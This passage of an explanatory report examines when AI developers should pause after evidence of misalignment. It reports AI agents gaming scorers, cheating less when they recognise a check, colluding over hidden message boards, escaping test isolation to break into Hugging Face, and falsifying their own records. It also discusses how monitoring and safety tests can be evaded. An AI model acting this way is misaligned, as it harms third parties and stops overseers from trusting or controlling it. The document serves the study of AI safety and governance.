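Adding the three gives the total for the eight routes. Anthropic accepts that the known kind exists, but considers it fairly harmless because the models seem to be trying to do the assigned task well, though sometimes by bad means. It thinks the widespread unknown kind is very unlikely. It is less confident about the kind that depends on the situation, because rare problems are easy to miss.

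Almost all of this depends on the earlier claim that the models are poor at secretly getting around oversight. If they are, finding no evidence of a plot is decent evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The same claim supports the argument that monitoring works. A misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, some of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and catching one would be enough to respond. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of detection, for example, the chance of catching at least one in thirty independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. But if the attempts all exploit the same blind spot, repeating them adds little to the chance of detection. The argument also covers only reversible harms. A model that copies itself out of the company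 may need to succeed just once, so Anthropic has to argue separately that it would catch or contain an escape.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long review of the document, that reading it left him less reassured about the misalignment argument. He accepts that catastrophe is unlikely for now but is inclined to call the risk medium. His broadest complaint is that ruling out eight routes to catastrophe that you thought of is little evidence about the ones you missed.

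Anthropic's position also assumes that its safeguards are running, and the report contains evidence that some were not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for a group of contractors for about eleven months. Separately, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started others that ran without monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. They were discovered because one deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

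Neither failure caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic disclosed both voluntarily. But the failures are a reason to lower s, because s should measure how much harm a safeguard prevents in a company where people misconfigure things and don't notice for months.

### Retraining that hides the problem

A more basic objection is that a company may remove the warning signs without changing what caused them. Training rewards or penalises behaviour that the company can observe. If the company trains against deception it finds in tests, the model may become more honest or better at recognising tests, and its score improves either way. The race ending of AI 2027 depicts this failure.

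*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on the problem, run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers measured what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training.

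On unfamiliar tasks, covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to include this idea, and more common when they removed it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of testing explained part of the improvement.

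Anthropic's August report describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating (known as reward hacking). On one coding test, the trained model cheated more than the original had. When the researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating, the trained model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the evaluation called for restraint, while the original model's behaviour hardly changed. When told that someone would check its work for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. When nothing suggested a score or a grader, it looked "pretty aligned", in Mowshowitz's words.

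The experiment shows that a model can cheat when it expects to get away with it and behave well when it recognises a check. An audit that happened to use only situations the model recognised as checks would have passed it. Because the researchers gave the model this fault on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by themselves.

A company can also damage its own evidence by accident. In several training runs, Anthropic unintentionally let the models' written reasoning influence their scores, which OpenAI tries to avoid. Anthropic estimated that this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. It had thought it had removed almost all such cases, then found more. It believes the problem made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

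### How defenders reply

Anthropic answers in the August report that its alignment tests are hard for a model to fool. It says it has stress-tested them against models that recognise when they are being tested, thinks it unlikely that training has fitted its models to the tests, and argues that a long assessment offers many chances to detect a hidden problem. When its researchers deliberately made models misaligned across many situations, the results were obvious. The company admits it has been less sure of this part of its argument since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test.

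Mowshowitz replies that the average effect of test awareness is the wrong thing to measure, because he expects awareness to undermine tests of a dangerously misaligned model much more than tests of a harmless one. He also thinks a company can fit its models to a test without training on it, because its staff know what they will measure and make choices accordingly.

Removing the cause of the misalignment is sometimes a better reply. In the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a faulty dataset meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour also taught it to behave badly. Fixing the data largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still retrained from a point before the fault. This avoids the objection because nobody had to trust a patched model. However, it works only when staff know which data caused the problem. If they don't know why a model is scheming, retraining it from an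 earlier point may produce the same result.

Defenders can also argue that if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it is fairly safe as long as it can't tell tests from real work. The company would then try to make the two hard to distinguish. The Mythos 5 incident counts against this argument, because the model's belief that it was in a simulation made it more willing to do harm. The tactic also becomes less effective as models get better at telling the difference.

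That last problem affects the whole case for continuing. The August argument depends on models being poor at hiding things, and a company that keeps developing them will probably make them better at it. Anthropic already reports less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. For one of the eight routes, Anthropic says it believes stronger safeguards would be possible and that it would pay for them if necessary. Mowshowitz asks it to say when they would become necessary and to commit in advance to what it would do then.

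## The case for pausing only together with rivals

A company that pauses alone has to worry about rivals who continue. Some people therefore think a pause makes sense only as a coordinated pause, which several developers or states observe together, with some means of checking on one another.

In the earlier calculation, if p × e is 5 percent and q, the extra danger from rivals, is 8 percent, a company without safeguards should not stop alone. If its rivals promise to stop too, and inspectors would catch nine out of ten cheats, q might fall by nine tenths, to 0.8 percent. Stopping would then clearly be right, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

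A coordinated pause can also last longer than the leading company's lead over its rivals. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, said he thinks alignment will take more than three months and probably more than a year, partly because a misaligned model may hide its faults.

### What the proposals ask for

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the argument most directly in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company is in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They want well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers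 at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This forecast is weaker than a promise, and they don't specify a trigger.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

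Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

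1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei warned that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He also said that pacing does not mean halting training.

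It isn't clear that Amodei would want a pause even if everyone joined it. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. A pause that included China would answer only the first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that covered all the relevant parties.

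Elon Musk's endorsement of the September essay has a similar gap. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not limit internal deployment, which is the source of OpenBrain's trouble in *AI 2027*.

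The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and they keep these AIs under guard and use them for alignment research. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

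The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it happened, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and it averts disaster. He recommends the plan anyway because he thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

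### Checking that the others have stopped

To verify a pause, inspectors have to confirm that known datacenters are doing only what their owners declare, and that no large datacenters are undeclared.

Finding the datacenters is the easier job because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that the other side can audit. It reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

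Satellite images can provide a further check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Inspectors evidently shouldn't rely on companies' own accounts of their construction.

Plan A calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent of hardware would need more than a decade to produce runaway progress, so that hardware hardly matters for a pause of a few months.

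That calculation depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expects researchers to discover a much more efficient learning method that runs on modest machines. The plan would require companies to publish their research, which could spread such a method quickly. Defenders reply that the plan also slows algorithmic research, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large computers. But if they are wrong about the need for large computers, counting chips would miss the most important violation, and that risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

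In a short pause, the hardest thing to check is what known datacenters are doing. Inspectors can't tell from a satellite image whether chips are serving customers or running a suspect model that is designing its successor. They would need equipment that reveals the type of work without exposing trade secrets. Alexander says this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. It would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new datacenter.

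Favaro and Clark are less optimistic about verification in general. They write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but add that such systems took decades to build. Their worry is compatible with the Plan A figures, because a country can know where a rival's chips are without knowing what they are computing.

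Human inspectors could do some of this work sooner. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to that of employees at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Someone with that access could check whether a company had stopped using a suspect model for internal work. However, Mowshowitz says the labs have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators at Anthropic also can't report on labs in China.

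### Whether rivals would want to stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. An agreement to pause therefore needs both checks that each side has stopped and penalties large enough to make stopping the better choice.

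Anthropic says it would pause frontier development if its rivals did. If its rivals have the same preference, they are all in what game theorists call an assurance game, where everyone would rather pause together and needs only to be confident that the others will. Verification could then provide most of what a joint pause requires.

A commentary from the National University of Singapore questions whether the American and Chinese governments have such preferences. It argues that the contest between them makes compliance "strategically irrational for either party", and that states are much less willing to accept the burdens of verification than they were with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replies that the nuclear comparison understates the reasons to stop, because a country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it, whereas its misaligned AI might, so winning the race is worth less than it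 appears.

If he is right, evidence of misalignment could change what rivals want. A company that catches its model scheming would have a reason to show rivals the evidence, especially if they train their models in much the same way. But rivals may suspect a trick, and even those who believe the evidence may not pause. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent's staff suspect their own model is misaligned, but the company continues development anyway.

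Two tabletop exercises, in which players took the roles of governments, companies and the AIs, suggest that it also matters who proposes the deal. Thomas Kwa played in both. In one, he writes, the American government was more worried and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected, and the AIs won easily.

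Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, its alternative is to win the race and accept some risk of AI takeover, so China will take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has little to offer when it proposes a pause to a leading country that isn't afraid of takeover. In the game, China couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil. The American labs also had no internal evidence to act on, because their tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided.

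This is one participant's account of two games, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Still, the bargaining argument makes sense without the games, and it implies that the leader's consent matters most. If the leader will stop only if the others do, the others may already be waiting for the leader to act.

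### When one rival refuses

If a pause needs everyone's agreement, the least willing developer can prevent it. If five developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Real developers influence each other, which could raise that figure, but the last one to stop gains the most from holding out.

In autumn 2026, general support for a slowdown did little to restrain AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes, and Anthropic kept announcing stronger models too. None of the companies broke a promise, because none had agreed to halt anything. President Trump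 rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

One reply is that a pause doesn't need every developer to join. Favaro and Clark's condition covers only those at or near the frontier, since a company far behind can't quickly exploit a halt. Another comes from Kokotajlo, who now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. His plan would remove much of rivals' veto over a pause, but it gives up the condition that they move together from the start.

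The more serious problem is that a joint pause would take too long to arrange once the evidence arrives. Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and the committee votes in October, which leaves no time to negotiate a treaty, let alone spend a year or two preparing the equipment to verify it. A committee that would pause only with its rivals would have to keep using Agent-4 during negotiations. In practice, it would end up with the CEO's compromise, whether or not the safeguards were good enough.

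A company could instead pause development for a fixed number of weeks, let outside evaluators confirm the pause, and use the time to ask rivals and governments to join. This limits what the company loses and gives the others a specific commitment to match. But rivals would know from the published end date how long they have to wait, and the company may know little more about its model when the pause ends than it did before.

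Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Freedom Bunker. The delay is an example of a leading company postponing training without waiting for its rivals, but not of one stopping after evidence of misalignment.

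A law could bind all American developers at once, without giving any of them a veto. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

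A waiting period helps here because it starts before anyone has found evidence or persuaded a rival. Fourteen days might well have run out before OpenBrain's researchers finished their memo, but 60 to 90 days would probably have kept Agent-4 away from its successor until after the vote. However, Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, the kind of work in which Agent-4 hid its findings from OpenBrain.

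## How strong the evidence of misalignment must be

A waiting period applies whether or not anyone suspects the model. The other responses depend on p, the chance that the model is dangerous, which a company must estimate from whatever evidence its staff happen to have found. A response with greater drawbacks requires a higher p.

People who agree on the downsides can still look at the same findings and reach very different estimates of how likely misalignment is, partly because some kinds of evidence are much easier to explain away than others.

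### From odd results to a hidden goal

The weakest evidence is an odd test result, such as a model doing worse at safety research than at equally hard work in other fields. The model may be holding back, but the test may also be badly written, or the result may be due to chance. A company that runs 1,000 tests, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, should expect about ten alarms even from a well-behaved model. One alarm therefore means little until staff have repeated the test and counted how many other tests they ran.

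Internal probes provide somewhat better evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes. But a probe detects a topic more easily than an intention, a problem OpenBrain's researchers face in the scenario AI 2027. A positive result is more informative if it occurs during work unrelated to that topic and if the same probe doesn't trigger when other models do the same work.

In a staged test, researchers set up a situation in which lying would help the model and see whether it lies. If it does, they have observed it lying, but only in an artificial setting. The model may have treated the story as fiction, or the instructions may have pushed it so hard towards a goal that lying looked like what the researchers wanted. They can check for this by changing the story and removing the pressure from the instructions.

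Unauthorised acts in real use don't have this weakness, but a single act can usually still be explained by carelessness or by the model misunderstanding what it was allowed to do. A chain of acts is harder to explain in these ways. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives an example with three copies of one model. The first, working as a programmer, writes a subtle flaw into security software. The second reviews the code and avoids writing the test that would expose the flaw. The third uses the flaw to try to take control of a computer in the datacenter. Either of the first two acts could be an ordinary mistake, but all three are very hard to explain unless the copies were working together against the company.

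The evidence is strongest when several teams, preferably using different methods, identify the same hidden goal and use it to correctly predict what the model will do in a new situation. Even then, they may have found a narrow habit that only looks like a goal in the situations they tried. A habit can be dangerous too, but it may be easier to train away.

This ranking is rough, because a probe that researchers have checked against dozens of models could be stronger evidence than one ambiguous act by a deployed model.

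### What three signals add up to

An internal memo will usually contain several weak findings and no strong one. To combine them, a reader needs a starting estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned, and a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is how many times more likely the finding is if the model is misaligned than if it isn't.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the model is misaligned. Redwood Research uses the same figure for a company that began with the researcher Joe Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate for scheming and then saw some reassuring evidence. As odds, 10 percent is 1 to 9. If the memo reports three signals with likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 2, the new odds are

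1/9 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/9,

or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73 percent. The first signal raises the estimate to 25 percent, the second to 57 percent and the third to 73 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether the model is misaligned, seeing one signal doesn't help you predict the others. But all three may have come from the same faulty test software, in which case the second and third mostly repeat the first. Counting only the strongest signal gives odds of 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a probability of about 31 percent.

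Most real memos would fall in between. Researchers can narrow the range by looking for a signal that the suspected common cause could not have produced, for example by repeating a test on separate software.

Suppose two committee members read this memo. Both trust the researchers, care equally about avoiding a disaster, and start with a 10 percent probability that the model is misaligned, but one treats the signals as independent and the other suspects the test software. They agree that half of misaligned models would cause a disaster if the company continued, and that a pause would prevent half of those disasters. The chance that a pause would prevent a disaster, p × e, is then about 18 percent for the first member and about 8 percent for the second. If q, the extra danger from rivals, is 10 percent, the first should vote to pause and the second to continue.

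A third member might accept the signals as independent but start at only 2 percent, because earlier alarms came to nothing. She ends up at about 33 percent and also votes to continue. The two who want to continue would need different evidence to change their minds. Another test on the same software might persuade her, but it would do little to persuade the colleague who distrusts the software. The committee may never discover this difference if it only argues about whether the evidence is "conclusive".

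The votes also depend on q. All three should vote to continue if q were 20 percent, and to stop if it were 5 percent. So no fixed strength of evidence is enough in every case.

### A baseline from early 2026

One public source a real company could use for its starting estimate is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the evaluator METR published in May 2026. It covers AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

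METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could remove non-public information or drop out silently, so the public version of the report may show them somewhat too favorably.

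### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability.

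About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

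Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But its staff had seen related behaviour well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
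| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI paused some evaluations, took the service offline and added protections; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
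| July 19 | Suspicious internal activity | OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI agrees that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

The June alert would have been easy to explain away, because suspicious network activity is roughly what one expects from a hacking test. As evidence of misalignment, it has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The same activity from a model filling in a spreadsheet would be much more alarming. OpenAI later traced the first attempt to get around the internet block to May 8, when an agent was doing a spreadsheet task in training. The message board began a few days later with an agent looking for a missing protein database. Someone who had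 known about the May events when the June alert came in would have had good reason to doubt that the hacking test explained everything.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding information that would help them fool an automated scorer. Stealing answers was not their main aim. Within four hours they had developed a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task without breaking in as instructed, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail anyone who had got the answer without following the instructions.

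METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could apparently have submitted their answers and passed.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents or strengthen the group. An agent could have several labels, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

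Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back in some way. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

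The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained successful fakes, all small and fairly obvious tests. The reasoning METR saw was almost always about fooling the automated scorer and rarely about fooling people. METR could not rule out better-hidden cases, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts.

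Seven hundred attackers are weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be, because nearly all were copies of one model, many had the same kind of impossible task, and they were reading and encouraging each other's messages. The number does make it hard to dismiss the attack as a freak result from one copy. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do alone or with a task it could finish.

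### Misalignment, a bad task or weak containment

One view is that the agents did what anyone should expect of systems that OpenAI had trained to score well. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had no honest way to succeed. The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, argued that the models had not chosen their own goal and called the attack reward hacking. He wrote before the full reports came out and thought the agents were trying to steal solutions, but his main point doesn't depend on that, because fooling the scorer is also a way to get a high score.

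Other observers put more weight on containment. A commenter on an online forum asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. OpenAI says that the agents needed some access to install software, and that the guardrails on its public products, which the test did not use, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In a passage of its report that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, OpenAI also wrote that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and called this a key driver of "the misaligned behavior".

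These explanations are compatible. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for ways to cheat, and the weak containment explains how they got as far as Hugging Face. But neither explains why the agents continued after recognising that they were out of bounds.

Training probably explains the models' behavior. Drawing on OpenAI's findings, Huckins (2026) reported in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that the models had been inadvertently trained to cheat and to communicate with each other. OpenAI says the research model was in training during the weeks when the unintended message board and internet access were available, which would have given it practice using both.

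The agents were misaligned if misalignment means following principles other than the ones the developer intended. ExploitGym's instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and no OpenAI employee wanted them to break into another company. But their misalignment was not adversarial, unlike Agent-4's in AI 2027. METR found no plan to resist OpenAI, and the agents mostly seem to have wanted to pass a test and help each other pass it.

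People still disagree about how much comfort to take from that. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, takes very little in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view. She compares the attack with the reward hacks that were publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In the attack, over a thousand agents cooperated for days to deceive a scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. To her this feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, which she expects would begin with control of the AI company.

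Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside a company within about six months. If they did, they could bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear as this one, because the agents involved hardly tried to hide from people and later ones might.

A commenter on her essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communication and concealment become useful for that. This account of the agents' motives is plausible but not very reassuring, because a model that treats anything useful as permitted could also avoid human oversight if doing so helped it complete the task.

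Cotra's figure of more than 50 percent is harder to assess because it rests on a judgement about how far the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition had advanced. Nobody knows how much further these would have to go. The agents still lacked the wish to stay hidden and keep power after the task was over, and more of the same training may or may not produce it.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical forum post, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary and that its report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. METR published some of that reasoning, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A fuller investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address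 the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the tasks are mainly at fault, OpenAI can remove the impossible ones, and if containment is, it can isolate the machines properly. But if the model is mainly at fault, those repairs would only remove the conditions in which staff happened to see the problem. A cautious company would make both repairs anyway, since neither requires giving up the model, but it would still have to decide whether to keep using the model.

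### What companies do after catching a model

If a company catches its AI trying to escape, the most obvious response is to stop using it. In *Catching AIs red-handed*, Redwood Research calls this the catch-then-shut-down plan. It admits that this may sound like an absurdly weak thing to ask, but thinks companies should commit to it in advance because they may have to act quickly, and many people with a stake in the model will strongly oppose shutting it down. Customers' contracts might even penalise the company for making the model unavailable.

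Redwood Research also thinks clear evidence that a model is scheming could make national regulation or international cooperation more likely, and would give researchers a real case to study. But that evidence may not be enough to stop the company from deploying the model. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* says safety researchers must plan for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models, including developers with no good justification.

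OpenAI's response to the July attack fits both expectations to some extent. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it, but kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to the public. There were reasons to treat the two models differently, since Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents and its public version has safeguards that were off during the tests. But OpenAI had never planned to sell the research model, while customers were already using Sol, so this incident alone can't show whether OpenAI would have shut down a valuable product on similar evidence.

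The attack also doesn't show how a company would respond to catching a schemer. Redwood Research is concerned with models that deliberately undermine their developer's safety measures, but METR found little sign that these agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's staff. Evidence of a plot against the company might produce a much stronger reaction, but it might also be less obvious than hundreds of agents breaking into someone else's servers.

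The incident seemed to change how people inside the companies read other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs think about developing stronger models safely. Dan Shipper, the head of the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". By then Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from test environments, and the British government's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's models. OpenAI later paused parts of its work on a different model, Astra, but mainly because of its hacking ability.

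Catch-then-shut-down also requires a company to recognise when it has caught a model misbehaving. By the end of June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders had connected the message board to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff did not treat it as a reason to stop the test. A promise to stop after catching a model would have made little difference that day unless it had specified that unauthorised messages between agents counted.

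## What a pause would halt

A promise to stop also has to specify what will stop. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but "stop" could apply to several kinds of work. Customers may be using one version of a frontier model while engineers write code with a newer one and a third is still in training. Each pause OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 was a narrow pause, which halts named activities with one model or class of models while the developer's other work continues. A narrow pause helps only if it covers the activity through which the model could do harm.

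### What each halt closes off

A public release is the most visible thing a company can stop. Stopping it keeps criminals from using the model and keeps the model off customers' computers. But work inside the company goes on as before, so a misaligned model can still sabotage research, shape its successor or try to escape.

Stopping internal deployment removes the model from the company's own code and systems, where it has the best chance of doing those things. But the model also acts during tests and training runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, so banning the use of their model for everyday work would not have prevented the attack.

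During RL training, a model can do harm because it is already acting, often with access to tools, and it can also learn bad habits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main attacking model. As the run went on, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often and sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI says training then reinforced the probing. Stopping the run early would have prevented some of that learning. But stopping training doesn't remove the habits and abilities a model already has, and the company can still use the model.

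During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network only predicts text and takes no actions, so pausing this stage removes little immediate danger. The pause mainly delays the next generation of models. It does nothing about a suspect model that already exists, unless that model is helping to choose or write the training data.

Automated AI research is one part of internal deployment. If a company takes a suspect model off this work, the model can no longer design its successor's training, and progress slows because people or weaker models have to do more. The model could still steal data or copy itself while doing other jobs, such as maintaining the company's servers.

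Tool use is part of most of these activities. Tools let a model run programs, search the web or send files. Without them, it can't break into a computer by itself, but it can still write flawed code that an engineer pastes into a project, or give bad advice about a training run. A strict ban on tools would halt most research and much RL training, which makes it one of the broadest restrictions a company can adopt.

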